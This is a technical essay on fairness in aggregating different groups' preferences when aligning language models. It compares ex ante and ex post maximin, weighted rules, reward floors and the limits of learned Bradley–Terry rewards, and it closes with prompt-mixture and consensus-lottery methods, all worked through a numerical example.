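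An ex post rule is paternalistic when it rejects a lottery that people understand and want. Fleurbaey considers the view that people should bear the consequences of the risks they take. He replies that a person may be responsible for deciding to gamble but not for being unlucky, so responsibility gives no reason to ignore bad luck. Moreover, a user who receives a sampled reply has usually not decided to gamble.

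The argument depends on whether the evaluator compares groups or users. With a separate draw for each user, about half the users will almost certainly get 0, which favors C if the evaluator compares users. Both groups will also almost certainly average close to 5, which favors the mixture if the evaluator compares groups.

Insurance produces the same disagreement. Fleurbaey describes a case in which low-risk people are much poorer than high-risk people, and a government requires everyone to buy full insurance at a common price. The requirement lowers the expected utility of the low-risk people, who are the worst-off group in expectation, so an ex ante egalitarian rejects it. But the people who end up worst off are the low-risk people who have bad luck, and insurance helps them. The only losers are low-risk people who have good luck, so a sufficiently egalitarian ex post evaluator approves.

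### Turning each result into an equal reward

The usual ex post rules are also flawed, because they can override a unanimous preference with no inequality to justify it. They apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each group's reward, add up the results and average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a model lacks a fact and can either guess or hedge. Guessing gives each group 9 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, with even chances, and hedging gives each group 4.5. Both groups prefer guessing, which has an expected reward of 5, and they receive equal rewards in every case. But the average sum of square roots is 4 for guessing and about 4.24 for hedging, so the rule selects hedging.

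Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each result back into units of reward before averaging. The equally distributed equivalent of a result is the reward e that would be exactly as good as the result if every group received it. With n groups and a concave function φ, it is usually

e(r₁, …, rₙ) = φ⁻¹((φ(r₁) + … + φ(rₙ))/n),

and the value of a policy is the average of e over the responses it may draw. When both groups have 9, e is 9, so guessing is now worth 5 and hedging 4.5. Under the square root, P and Q each have an equivalent of (√10/2)² = 2.5, so their mixture is worth 2.5 and C is worth 4.

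Fleurbaey proves that dominance leads to a rule of this kind if we add two weak forms of the Pareto principle, one for cases where all the groups face exactly the same risk and one for cases with no risk. The proof for a continuous ranking first uses dominance to show that replacing each result with its equal equivalent doesn't change the value of a policy. Every group then faces the same lottery over rewards, so by the Pareto principle for equal risks, we must rank policies by the expected reward in that lottery.

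The function φ determines how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. Bovens describes a one-parameter family in which φ(r) = r¹⁻ᵞ for γ below 1. At γ = 0, the equivalent is the average, so the mixture of P and Q is worth 5. The mixture's value falls to 4 at a γ of about 0.24 and to 0 at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, the equivalent of any result approaches its smallest reward, and the rule becomes ex post maximin. Ex post maximin therefore respects unanimous preferences when the groups share a risk equally. An evaluator can also rank C above the mixture with much less aversion to inequality than ex post maximin implies.

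Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) reach maximin by a different argument in *Fair management of social risk*. They require society's ranking to follow expected utility and to satisfy a strengthened Pareto condition for risky options. The ranking of riskless outcomes must also not depend on people's attitudes to risk. Under mild further assumptions, only maximin meets these requirements.

Mongin and Pivato point out that the rule cannot accommodate Diamond's objection. It gives the coin toss between P and Q the same value as always answering P.

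### Groups that the choice doesn't affect

A second objection to ex post maximin is that its choice can depend on the reward of a group that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose that guessing gives group A either 9 or 1, with even chances, and hedging gives it 4, while group B gets 4 either way. A prefers guessing, which gives it 5 in expectation. Ex post maximin scores guessing at ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 and hedging at 4, so it picks hedging. If B's fixed reward were 10, the rule would pick guessing, and if it were 0, the two options would tie.

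Fleurbaey shows that this problem is hard to avoid. Consider three options in a world with two equally likely states:

- Safe: both groups get 2.
- Solo gamble: A gets 4.1 or 0.1, and B gets 2.
- Shared gamble: both groups get 2.9 or both get 0.9.

If A decides a risk that only A bears, the solo gamble is better than the safe option, because A expects 2.1 from it. The safe option is better than the shared gamble, from which both groups expect 1.9, so the solo gamble should be better than the shared one. But the smallest reward is higher under the shared gamble in both states (2.9 against 2, and 0.9 against 0.1), so by dominance the shared gamble is better. Fleurbaey proves that the only rules that satisfy dominance and also let a subgroup decide its own shared risks are essentially weighted sums.

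The usual example is past generations, whose welfare can no longer change. It seems odd that a decision about future risks should depend on how well the dead lived. Fleurbaey replies that people do worry that their descendants will be worse off than their ancestors, and that the level of an unaffected group is somewhat informative. In the first example, because B is at 4, the evaluator knows that the worst-off group can't end up above 4 and may end up below it. For a language model, the problem is that adding a reward model for a group with no stake in a question can change the answer.

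The rule also favors risks that people share. Fleurbaey compares three hazards that each threaten two people and cause one expected death. The first kills exactly one of them, the second gives each an independent ½ chance of dying, and the third kills both or neither. With a strictly concave φ, the first hazard is the most urgent to prevent and the third is the least urgent. Many of us have the opposite intuition about catastrophes. He suggests this intuition comes from worrying that a catastrophe will endanger later generations, whom the evaluator should include in the population from the start.

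### Choosing before or after the uncertainty resolves

The value of a rule can also depend on when a developer applies it. In the earlier case of two equally likely prompts, A has 10 at stake on the first and 6 on the second, and B has the reverse. If the developer applies maximin before knowing which prompt will arrive, each group gets its favorite on the prompt where it gains 10, and each has an expected gain of 5. If the developer applies maximin to each prompt separately after it arrives, each group has an expected gain of 3.75.

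Myerson's linearity condition, which leads to utilitarianism, requires that planning early give everyone the average of what waiting would give. The equal-weighted sum meets it here, because the developer gives the same answers either way, but maximin does not. His second theorem uses a weaker condition, concavity, under which nobody loses by planning early. He shows that a rule must be utilitarian or egalitarian if it meets this condition, never passes up a change that would benefit everyone, and makes the same choice after unchosen options are removed. Unlike most other rules, maximin therefore gives no group a reason to put off the decision.

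Following such a plan is harder than agreeing on it. On the first prompt, the plan gives B nothing, and a developer who recomputed the minimum for that prompt alone would raise the probability of B's favorite answer from 0 to 62.5%.

### Recomputing the minimum in the middle of a reply

The same problem can arise within one reply, because a model writes it a token at a time. Suppose the first few words of P take A's side. The model can then finish P, or reverse itself and produce an awkward reply worth 3 to each group. The same is true after the first words of Q. At the start, the best plan under ex ante maximin is to toss a coin and then finish the chosen answer, which gives each group an expected 5.

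But after the opening of P, A expects 10 from finishing and B expects 0. If the system recomputes the maximin objective at that point, reversing is better, because the smallest reward is then 3 instead of 0. The same happens after the opening of Q, so the model always reverses and each group gets 3, which is less than it expected under the plan and less than C would have given. A developer who foresees this and can't prevent it should choose C from the start.

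One way to keep to the plan is to fix the group weights at the start and use them until the reply is finished. With a weight of ½ on each group, finishing P is worth 5 and reversing is worth 3, so the model finishes P. P and Q are tied under these weights, so the system also has to keep the odds between the two openings even.

Another way is Epstein and Segal's remedy, which counts the branch that didn't occur. If the model would have finished Q after the other opening, finishing P gives both groups an overall expectation of 5. Reversing gives A 1.5 and B 6.5, so the smaller expectation falls from 5 to 1.5. This calculation is valid only if the model would have finished Q, so the commitment has to cover both openings. An operator can make this simpler by choosing a side at random before the first token and instructing the model to write that side's answer.

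Training on complete replies, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids the problem because the algorithm compares the groups' expected rewards under the whole policy. The danger is greater for a system that steers each token by the rewards the groups can expect from that point on. Ex post maximin is consistent in either case. It scores each complete reply by its smallest group reward, and a policy that maximizes the expected score at the start also maximizes it after any opening. Fleurbaey and colleagues think inconsistency over time is less serious for ex ante rules than violating dominance, since Epstein and Segal have offered a fix for the inconsistency.

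### Weighted averages of the two objectives

A developer who finds both principles attractive can give some weight to each. The simplest combined rule puts a weight θ between 0 and 1 on the ex ante objective and the rest on the ex post objective:

W = θ · min over groups of E[r_g(y)] + (1 − θ) · E[min over groups of r_g(y)].

Adding two responses to the example shows how it works. D gives 7 to A and 3 to B, and E gives 3 to A and 7 to B. D might argue for A's position while presenting B's fairly, and E might do the reverse. An even mixture of D and E gives each group an expected 5, like the mixture of P and Q, but the worse-off group always gets 3.

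| Policy | Ex ante value | Ex post value | W at θ = 0.25 | W at θ = 0.5 | W at θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q, even chances | 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| D or E, even chances | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Always C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixture of D and E scores 3 + 2θ, so it beats C when θ is greater than ½. The mixture of P and Q scores 5θ, so it beats C only when θ is greater than 0.8. In general, an even mixture of (a, b) and (b, a), with a greater than b, beats a compromise worth c to each group when θ is greater than 2(c − b)/(a − b). Milder partisan answers therefore let a lottery beat the compromise at a lower θ, as long as they don't lower the total too much.

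Pure ex ante maximin doesn't distinguish the mixture of D and E from the mixture of P and Q, because both have a value of 5. Any positive weight on the ex post objective breaks the tie in favor of D and E, which guarantees the worse-off group 3 points without lowering anyone's expected reward. Bovens allows a policy analyst to rank concerns in strict order, so that the second only breaks ties in the first. An analyst who puts expected rewards first and results second would also choose D and E over P and Q, but would still reject a guaranteed compromise worth 4.99.

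Fleurbaey and colleagues object that combined rules typically violate both Pareto and dominance, as W does in the example at θ = 0.75. It violates Pareto by ranking C above the mixture of P and Q, although both groups expect more from the mixture. It violates dominance by ranking the mixture of D and E above C, although the worse-off group has less under either D or E than under C. The combined rule does satisfy the weaker principle that a policy better on both objectives always scores higher. A developer has to decide whether occasionally violating both principles is worse than ignoring one of them completely.

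Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more general family of combined rules, called min-of-means, in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*. Each rule in the family uses several sets of weights. A set assigns a weight to every pair of a person and a possible result, and its weights add up to 1. The rule computes a weighted average with each set and keeps the smallest. The family includes the average of the ex ante and ex post versions of a rule based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

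Mongin and Pivato illustrate min-of-means with four sets of weights. In the language model example, these weights give a score of 3 to always answering P, 4 to the mixture of P and Q, 4 to always answering C, and 4.6 to the mixture of D and E. The rule scores the coin toss between P and Q higher than a fixed partisan answer, as Diamond wanted, and it also gives higher scores to results that are fair after the draw. Mongin and Pivato object that nobody has explained how to choose the weights.

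*An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* adds a quadratic term to a Gini-type measure so that correlations between people's results count. The measure can favor a mixture over an unfair allocation, and certain fairness over fairness in expectation. Saito's 2013 work, which Fleurbaey and colleagues mention, combines ex ante and ex post fairness in a similar way to describe individuals who care about fairness.

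The weighted rule is easy to fit into existing training methods. For fixed group weights, a response's score is θ times its weighted reward plus (1 − θ) times its smallest group reward. With weights of ½ and θ = 0.75, D and E score 4.5, C scores 4, and P and Q score 3.75. The developer only has to add a term computed from the group rewards and doesn't need a new reward model.

### Floors on every response

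A developer may find it easier to set a floor f on each group's reward from any single response than to choose θ. The developer then excludes every response whose smallest group reward is below f and applies ex ante maximin to the rest. In the linear program, this sets the probabilities of the excluded responses to 0, so with m groups, some optimal lottery still uses at most m responses.

In the example, a floor of 3 excludes P and Q. The best remaining policy is the even mixture of D and E, and each group still expects 5, so raising the floor from 0 to 3 doesn't reduce either group's expected welfare. A floor above 3 and up to 4 leaves only C, and each group then expects one point less. No response meets a floor above 4. Without D and E, any floor above 0 and up to 4 would leave only C.

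A floor doesn't restore dominance, because C is still better than D and E for the worse-off group after every draw. It does limit the shortfall from C to one point in this example, whereas the mixture of P and Q falls short by four points. Maximin over expected rewards also respects ex ante Pareto among the responses that meet the floor.

Training alone won't enforce a floor, because the KL penalty leaves some probability on every response the starting model could give. Suppose the starting model gives P, Q, C, D and E equal probability, and the developer trains it with ex ante maximin and a penalty weight τ of 1. P, Q, D and E tie in weighted reward, so each gets a probability of about 22.9%, and C gets 8.4%. The model therefore gives a strongly partisan answer 46% of the time, although D and E would do just as well on the ex ante objective.

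The operator could then check each reply with the group reward models and draw again whenever either group's reward falls below the floor. With a floor of 3, the probabilities become about 42.2% each for D and E and 15.5% for C. Each group's expected reward falls only from 4.92 to 4.84, and the worse-off group always gets at least 3. This guarantee depends on accurate reward estimates, and it means little unless a reward of 3 is comparably good for both groups.

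### Near-fairness in every outcome

Researchers who study the division of indivisible goods pursue a similar goal, which they call "best of both worlds." They look for a lottery that is exactly fair in expectation and nearly fair in every outcome. Chen and Long summarize the main results. Aziz and colleagues showed that when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, a lottery can be envy-free ex ante and also guarantee that every outcome is envy-free up to one good, meaning that anyone who envies another person's bundle would stop if one suitable good were removed from it. Babaioff and colleagues combined equal expected shares with a guaranteed portion of a fair share in every outcome. Feldman and colleagues extended the approach to goods that may be worth less together than separately, but guaranteed only half of exact envy-freeness in expectation.

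The earlier policy for three contested prompts, which answers P on one, Q on another and tosses a coin on the third, has a similar property. Whichever way the coin lands, one group gets its favorite answer on two prompts and the other on one, so the gap is always one prompt.

These results assume that whoever divides the goods knows all of them in advance. Chen and Long show that such guarantees can be impossible when goods arrive one at a time. They prove that if a randomized method can guarantee some level of fairness in every outcome it might produce, then a deterministic method can guarantee the same level. Either method must assign each good immediately and permanently, knowing only the number of people and the goods that have arrived so far. An adversary chooses the sequence of goods in advance, independently of any random draws.

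The proof of the lemma builds the deterministic method from the randomized one. When a good arrives, the deterministic method gives it to the first person on a fixed list who has a positive chance of receiving it under the randomized method, given the earlier assignments. The randomized method could have produced the resulting allocation, so that allocation must meet the same guarantee. Neoh and Teh had proved that no deterministic method can guarantee any positive fraction of several standard fairness measures in this setting, including envy-freeness up to one good. By the lemma, no randomized method can either. The lemma doesn't limit average fairness, since a bad outcome may be very unlikely.

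The same reasoning applies to a floor for a language model. If every response in a lottery meets the floor, a policy that always gives one of those responses meets it too. Always answering C guarantees a floor of 4, the highest of any policy in the example. Mixing D with E raises the worse-off group's expected reward from 3 to 5, but the guaranteed minimum remains 3.

Chen and Long also consider guarantees that may fail with a small probability, which suit a model that samples its replies without a filter. Under ex ante maximin with τ = 1, the five-response model gives the worse-off group at least 3 only 54% of the time. Lowering τ doesn't help, because P and Q stay tied with D and E. Under the weighted rule with θ = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, that share rises above 99.9%, and each group still expects nearly 5.

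## Whether a learned reward scale can support an expectation

A developer who combines the two objectives or adds a floor still needs rewards that can be averaged and compared between groups. The running example assigned rewards of 10, 4 and 0 without defining what they measure. In practice, a developer would fit the rewards to annotators' comparisons, so they would summarize how often people in a group choose one response over another. The ex ante case for a lottery also requires the rewards to describe how the group would choose between gambles.

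### What a reward gap measures

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the rewards shows that a reward gap is the log-odds of a choice:

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that an annotator picks y over y′. Group A's gap of 6 between P and C means that its annotators pick P about 403 times for every time they pick C. Its gap of 4 between C and Q means odds of about 55 to 1.

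Group A expects more from the even mixture than from C only because the reward gap between P and C, which is 6, is larger than the gap between C and Q, which is 4. These gaps correspond to 99.75% and 98.2% agreement among annotators, a difference that is hard to measure. If 100 annotators from group A compared P with C, there is a 78% chance that all of them would pick P, and the best-fitting gap would then be infinite. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the amount of data needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model grows exponentially with the largest reward.

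Even with unlimited data, agreement among people is a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the reward model assigns the two corrections equal value.

The gaps also depend on how carefully people choose. Suppose group B's annotators rush and make enough mistakes to halve their fitted gaps. Maximin then raises the probability of Q to two-thirds, as in the earlier case where Q was worth only 5 to B. B therefore gains influence because its annotators were careless.

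Comparisons between sure responses also give no direct information about attitudes to risk. Two users may both rank P above C and C above Q, with equal consistency, even though one would take an even gamble between P and Q over C and the other would not. A stochastic policy is a lottery over responses, so a preference between models is a preference between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum assume that these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from a record of which responses won. Their result concerns a single developer's preferences, so the problem arises even without disagreement between groups.

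### Two changes to the running example

Suppose each group's attitude to lotteries follows the square root of its fitted reward. The rankings of P, C and Q stay the same, but the even mixture now gives each group an expected value of 1.58 and C gives each group 2, so C is better for each group.

If group A keeps its original rewards and group B's all rise by 3, the gaps within each group stay the same, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons exactly as well as before. P now gives group A 10 and group B 3, and Q gives them 0 and 13. Maximin equalizes the groups' expected rewards, 10p and 3p + 13(1 − p), which raises p, the probability of P, from 0.5 to 0.65.

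| Rewards | Even mixture, smaller expected reward | C, smaller reward | Best ex ante policy | Best response ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | P 50%, Q 50% | C |
| Square roots of all rewards | 1.58 | 2 | Always C | C |
| 3 added to B's rewards | 5 | 4 | P 65%, Q 35% | C |
| 5 added to B's rewards | 5 | 4 | P 75%, Q 25% | P |

Adding a constant to B's rewards changes the best odds, but both groups still expect more from the even mixture than from C. Taking square roots of the rewards reverses this, so both groups expect more from C. The ex ante Pareto case for the lottery therefore depends only on each group's own attitude to gambles, while choosing the odds by maximin also requires comparing reward levels between groups.

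Within one prompt, applying the same increasing function f to both groups' rewards doesn't change the ex post choice. The smaller of f(r_A) and f(r_B) is f of the smaller reward, so the response with the highest minimum stays the same. But the transformation can change which model has the higher average over prompts. A model whose smallest rewards on two prompts are 9 and 0 beats one that scores 4 on both, by 4.5 to 4, but after taking square roots it loses by 1.5 to 2. The ex post choice also depends on comparing reward levels between groups. Adding 5 to only B's rewards raises P's smallest reward to 5, and P replaces C as the choice.

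Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general version of this point. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, which can differ between groups and between prompts. Under weak regularity conditions, only weighted sums of group rewards rank responses the same way whatever the constants are, which excludes maximin and the product. They prefer the average, though they accept that a policymaker may have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight. The average is still sensitive to careless annotators. If carelessness halved B's gaps, P's total would be 10 and Q's 5.

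### Whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being

A developer who knew how each group chose between gambles could replace the fitted rewards with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are defined so that their expected values represent those choices. But these utilities might not measure how well off people are. Harsanyi's theorem makes social value a weighted sum of such utilities, and Sen and Weymark raised this objection to his claim that the theorem justifies utilitarianism.

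Greaves explains the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The axioms fix a person's utility function except for its zero and its unit. But any increasing function of it ranks sure outcomes the same way, and well-being might be one of those functions. Suppose that well-being is the square of utility. Then P, C and Q give group A well-being of 100, 16 and 0, and Harsanyi's rule adds up the square roots of people's well-being. That is a prioritarian rule, under which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

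Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing a "camouflage operation," in which society would use a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to represent that person's interests but refuse to call it welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point, but had a good reason for failing to. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" probably didn't refer to any one numerical scale. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. "Twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, so the question has no answer until someone chooses a meaning. On this view, Harsanyi chose a scale for well-being, and there was no further fact about it for him to prove.

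She also compares his choice with alternatives, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two outcomes. There might be many such levels between two states that we regard as almost equally good. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking, so it has some connection to how much a change matters.

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead add a separate measure of well-being to the theory, with axioms that require it to agree with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves objects that this measure is uninterpreted mathematics unless "well-being" already has a definite scale. She admits that her argument about the word's meaning is inconclusive. If the word referred to a scale other than von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, Sen and Weymark's objection would succeed.

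Her defense doesn't cover Bradley–Terry rewards, which are inferred from how consistently people choose one sure response over another. It also doesn't justify comparisons between people. She accepts a second objection, that each person's utility has its own unit, so Harsanyi's premises support at most a weighted sum. Maximin needs comparable levels as well as comparable units, so the arbitrary constant in group B's rewards remains a problem even if a developer measures attitudes to lotteries perfectly.

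### Average reward from anonymous comparisons

Many datasets record which response won but not who chose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative. In the running example with equal groups, nearly everyone in A picks P over C and nearly everyone in B picks C, so P wins about 50.8% of these comparisons. The pooled reward gap is about 0.03, but the gap in average reward is 1, because P averages 5 across the groups and C averages 4.

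Pooled comparisons can also hide which response has the higher average reward. If everyone prefers y to y′ by a reward gap of 1, then 73% of choices go to y. The share is also 73% if three-quarters of people prefer y by 3.65 and the rest prefer y′ by 20, but then y′ has the higher average reward, by about 2.3.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably solve this problem when people differ. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 1,000, and add indifferent people until the original members make up one person in 1,000. The average rewards don't change, but 99.9% of annotators now choose at random. Larger multipliers, with more indifferent people to match, bring the comparisons as close as we like to coin tosses, whichever response has the higher average reward. An algorithm with a fixed amount of data therefore can't guarantee a ranking better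 than chance.

Halpern and colleagues report a bound on the loss in average reward when every reward lies between 0 and 1 and annotators choose more consistently as a parameter η grows. For large η, even the best rule may obtain only about 2/η of the highest possible average reward, or roughly a tenth when η is 20. Ordinary reward learning without the KL penalty can select a policy that obtains only about 1/η or less.

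The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136.

Knowing which choices came from the same person helps. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, so it can't support an egalitarian objective. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. In the example, people who pick P over C would almost always pick C over Q, while indifferent people would pick C over Q only half the time.

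Shirali and colleagues also consider data in which every type of person judges every pair of responses. They show that a consistent training objective exists for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, but with more than three types, any such objective must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type, as MaxMin-RLHF does for each group, and averaging the rewards. This recovers the reward gaps within each type if its members share one reward function, but leaves the constants undetermined.

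### Asking people about gambles or money

The standard gamble is a direct way to measure attitudes to lotteries. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls it a common method and reports using it with 15 participants. For a language model, an interviewer would offer a member of group A either C for certain or a gamble that gives P with probability p and Q otherwise, and vary p until the person was indifferent. If we set the utility of P to 1 and that of Q to 0, the utility of C is p. With the original rewards, A is indifferent at p = 0.4. With their square roots, A is indifferent at p = 0.63 and so rejects the even gamble.

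This method assumes that people understand probabilities and obey independence. It also covers only a single decision, and someone who refuses a gamble on one reply may accept it over 100 replies. People also make mistakes when choosing between gambles, so *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the amount of noise together with the utility function instead of assuming a fixed amount. Its tests use a simulated decision maker. Even perfect answers wouldn't show how A's gain from P compares with B's gain from Q.

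Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people and fitted a reward model so that the difference between two responses' rewards matches the amount. On held-out data, its squared error in predicting the amounts was about 56% lower than that of a model trained on ordinary comparisons. This is evidence that the amounts contain information comparisons lack, but it doesn't show that the amounts predict choices between lotteries.

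The method assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1 to each annotator, and the payments were hypothetical. To make the annotators comparable, the method divides each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in how people use money, but also any real difference in how much they care.

### Normalized rewards and win rates

Normalizing is easier because it needs no new data. A developer can set the reward for each group's worst response to 0 and for its best to 1, which removes both the arbitrary constant and the effect of uniformly smaller gaps. If 3 has been added to B's rewards, for example, normalizing restores the even mixture. It doesn't correct for attitudes to risk. When the rewards are square roots, C is worth 0.63 and still beats the mixture's 0.5.

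Normalizing assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to every group. It also makes the result depend on responses that no policy would use. Suppose we add to the original example a response R worth 0 to A and −10 to B. B's normalized rewards for P, C and Q become 0.5, 0.7 and 1, while A's remain 1, 0.4 and 0. Maximin then raises the probability of P from 1/2 to 2/3, although the model never gives R.

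Sriraman and Block question whether any numerical reward exists beyond the ranking that comparisons reveal. They replace expected reward with the win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats a response from a chosen comparator, with a tie counting as half a win. Transforming the rewards doesn't change the win rate as long as their order stays the same. The win rate is also a meaningful average because it is an ordinary probability.

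The choice of measure also affects conclusions about training methods. Earlier work found that sampling several responses and returning the one with the highest predicted reward is suboptimal for expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for win rate when the number of samples is well chosen. The two results also rest on different assumptions about errors in the reward model.

Computing a win rate separately for each group removes most of the dispute between the lottery and the compromise, but only because win rates ignore how much people care. If the comparator gives P, Q and C equal chances, group A's win rates are 5/6 for P, 1/2 for C and 1/6 for Q. The even mixture of P and Q then scores 1/2 with each group, as does C, and the two tie in this way whenever the comparator gives P and Q equal chances. If the comparator gives P 60% of the time and Q and C 20% each, the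 mixture's win rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, against 30% and 70% for C. The mixture is then better under maximin, because its lower win rate is 40% and C's is 30%.

These figures would be the same whether C was worth 0.01 or 9.99 to each group, because they depend only on how each group ranks the responses. Some methods use more than the ranking and build lotteries from the margins by which people prefer one response to another. Without further assumptions, though, those margins measure how many people agree, not how much is at stake for them.

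## Language model methods that randomize on purpose

The KL penalty in ordinary training leaves some variety in a model's answers, whether or not that variety benefits anyone. Researchers have also proposed methods that produce a lottery deliberately, by computing the probabilities first and then sampling from them. Mixtures of system prompts and lotteries in the ex ante core work by averaging scores of how good each response is for each group or person. Maximal lotteries and random dictatorship need only people's rankings of the responses.

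To compare the methods, suppose that 60% of users belong to group A and 40% to group B, with the rewards of the running example. Every member of A ranks P first, C second and Q last, and every member of B ranks them in the opposite order.

### Mixtures of system prompts

The wording of a question can make a language model's answer worse. Xu and colleagues had a language model grade replies from five other models. On medical questions, replies to wordings that suggested low health literacy scored about 0.12 worse for information dilution (leaving out or weakening substance, such as a clinical threshold) and 0.11 worse for completeness. An operator can add a system prompt that tells the model to keep such details, but a prompt that fixes one weakness may leave another. Xu and colleagues therefore choose a probability distribution over prompts.

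The experiments cover two domains, medicine and consumer finance. GPT-5.4 wrote 55 prompts for each domain, with five wordings for each of 11 goals, such as avoiding replies that only refer the user to a professional. Each domain has 60 questions, each in 24 versions that differ in language, signs of literacy and similar features. The grader scored dilution, completeness and actionability, so there are 72 combinations of measure and version.

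The weights come from the linear program for maximin, with scores to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. The only extra constraint limits the mixture's mean score over all 72 pairs to at most 0.5% above that of the single prompt with the lowest mean. With so many pairs, the corner argument would allow positive weight on all 55 prompts, but the solutions used only two to six.

Because a single prompt is a mixture with all its weight on one prompt, the best mixture can't have a higher worst score than the best single prompt that satisfies the same limit on the mean. Xu and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the 20 questions per domain that they used to choose the weights, and they tested the choices on the other 40. The table shows the worst of the 72 scores, averaged over the ten combinations of model and domain.

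| Choice of system prompt | Worst score, questions used for choosing | Worst score, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | – | 2.50 |
| Single prompt with the best mean | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| Single prompt with the best worst score | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Mixture without a limit on the mean | 1.96 | 2.17 |
| Mixture with the limit | 2.02 | 2.17 |

Adding one good prompt accounts for most of the improvement. The unlimited mixture beat the single prompt with the highest worst score by 0.11 on the questions used to choose them, but only by 0.03 on the held-out questions. A program that adjusts 55 weights to fit 20 questions will partly overfit.

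In eight of the ten combinations, the unlimited mixture still had a lower worst held-out score than any of the single prompts that three other selection rules picked, beating the best of them by 0.002 to 0.056. In the other two, it was worse by 0.008 and 0.035.

Xu and colleagues prefer the version with the limit on the mean and ran significance tests on it. Its average over the worst quarter of the 72 pairs was better than that of every single-prompt rule in all ten combinations, and the differences were statistically significant. Its worst score, which the method minimizes, was not significantly better than that of the prompt with the best mean (p = 0.11) or the prompt with the best worst score (p = 0.22).

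The guarantee concerns expected scores, so it is ex ante, and it covers only the questions used for choosing. Xu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between users or between draws. One held-out question asks how a family trust differs from a regular investment trust. The single prompt with the best mean produced a reply that scored 4 for dilution, 4 for completeness and 2 for actionability. The mixture's most heavily weighted prompt produced a reply that scored 1, 1 and 2, but that prompt's weight is only 0.506, so nearly half of users would draw one of three other prompts, whose replies Xu and colleagues don't describe. Two of those three stress actionability, as did the prompt behind the poor reply.

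Another mixture, for GLM5 on medical questions, contains just two prompts. One does better on dilution and completeness, and the other on actionability. The mixture looks balanced on average, but each user gets a reply from only one of them.

Unlike A and B in the running example, none of these groups wants what another rejects. All 24 would welcome a complete and usable answer, so a better prompt could make the lottery unnecessary, just as a compromise worth more than 5 does in the example. If an operator applied the method to the 60/40 case, with one prompt that leads to P and another that leads to Q, it would mix the two responses evenly, because the program has one condition per group and ignores group size.

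### Consensus statements from the ex ante core

The number of people matters in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Carter Blair and Kate Larson, which aims to produce a text that represents several people who have each written down an opinion. A person's utility from a statement is the probability that a language model prompted with their opinion would write it, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the statement's tokens.

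Blair and Larson look for a lottery over statements that is in the ex ante core, meaning that no coalition could do better by using its proportional share of the probability as it liked. With n people, and U_i(p) for person i's expected utility under lottery p, the lottery p is in the core if there is no coalition S and no lottery p′ such that

(|S|/n) · U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p) for everyone in S, with strict inequality for at least one member.

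In the 60/40 case with ten people, if the rewards are treated as utilities, always answering C is outside the core. The six members of A could put their 60% share on P and each expect 6 instead of 4. They could also block the even mixture of P and Q, which gives them 5. The four members of B could block a policy of always answering P, because they get nothing from P and would each expect 4 from putting their 40% share on Q.

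To find a lottery that no coalition can block, Blair and Larson maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. This is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of those utilities, a concave problem that standard algorithms solve. In the 60/40 case, the solution gives P a probability of 60% and Q 40%, so members of A have an expected utility of 6 and members of B have 4.

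No coalition can block the lottery p* that maximizes the sum of log utilities. Moving a little probability from p* to any statement X can't raise that sum, so the ratios U_i(X)/U_i(p*) add up to at most n over all n people. The same bound holds for any lottery p′, because its utilities are averages over statements. If a coalition S could block p* with p′, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one member's would be higher. The ratios within S alone would then add up to more than n, which contradicts the bound.

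The same sum determines whether the compromise, C, enters the lottery. The ratio for C is 4/6 for each of the six members of A and 4/4 for each of the four members of B. These add up to 8, which is less than 10, so C gets no probability. C would enter the lottery if everyone valued it at more than 5, and at 6 or above the best lottery would give C all the probability.

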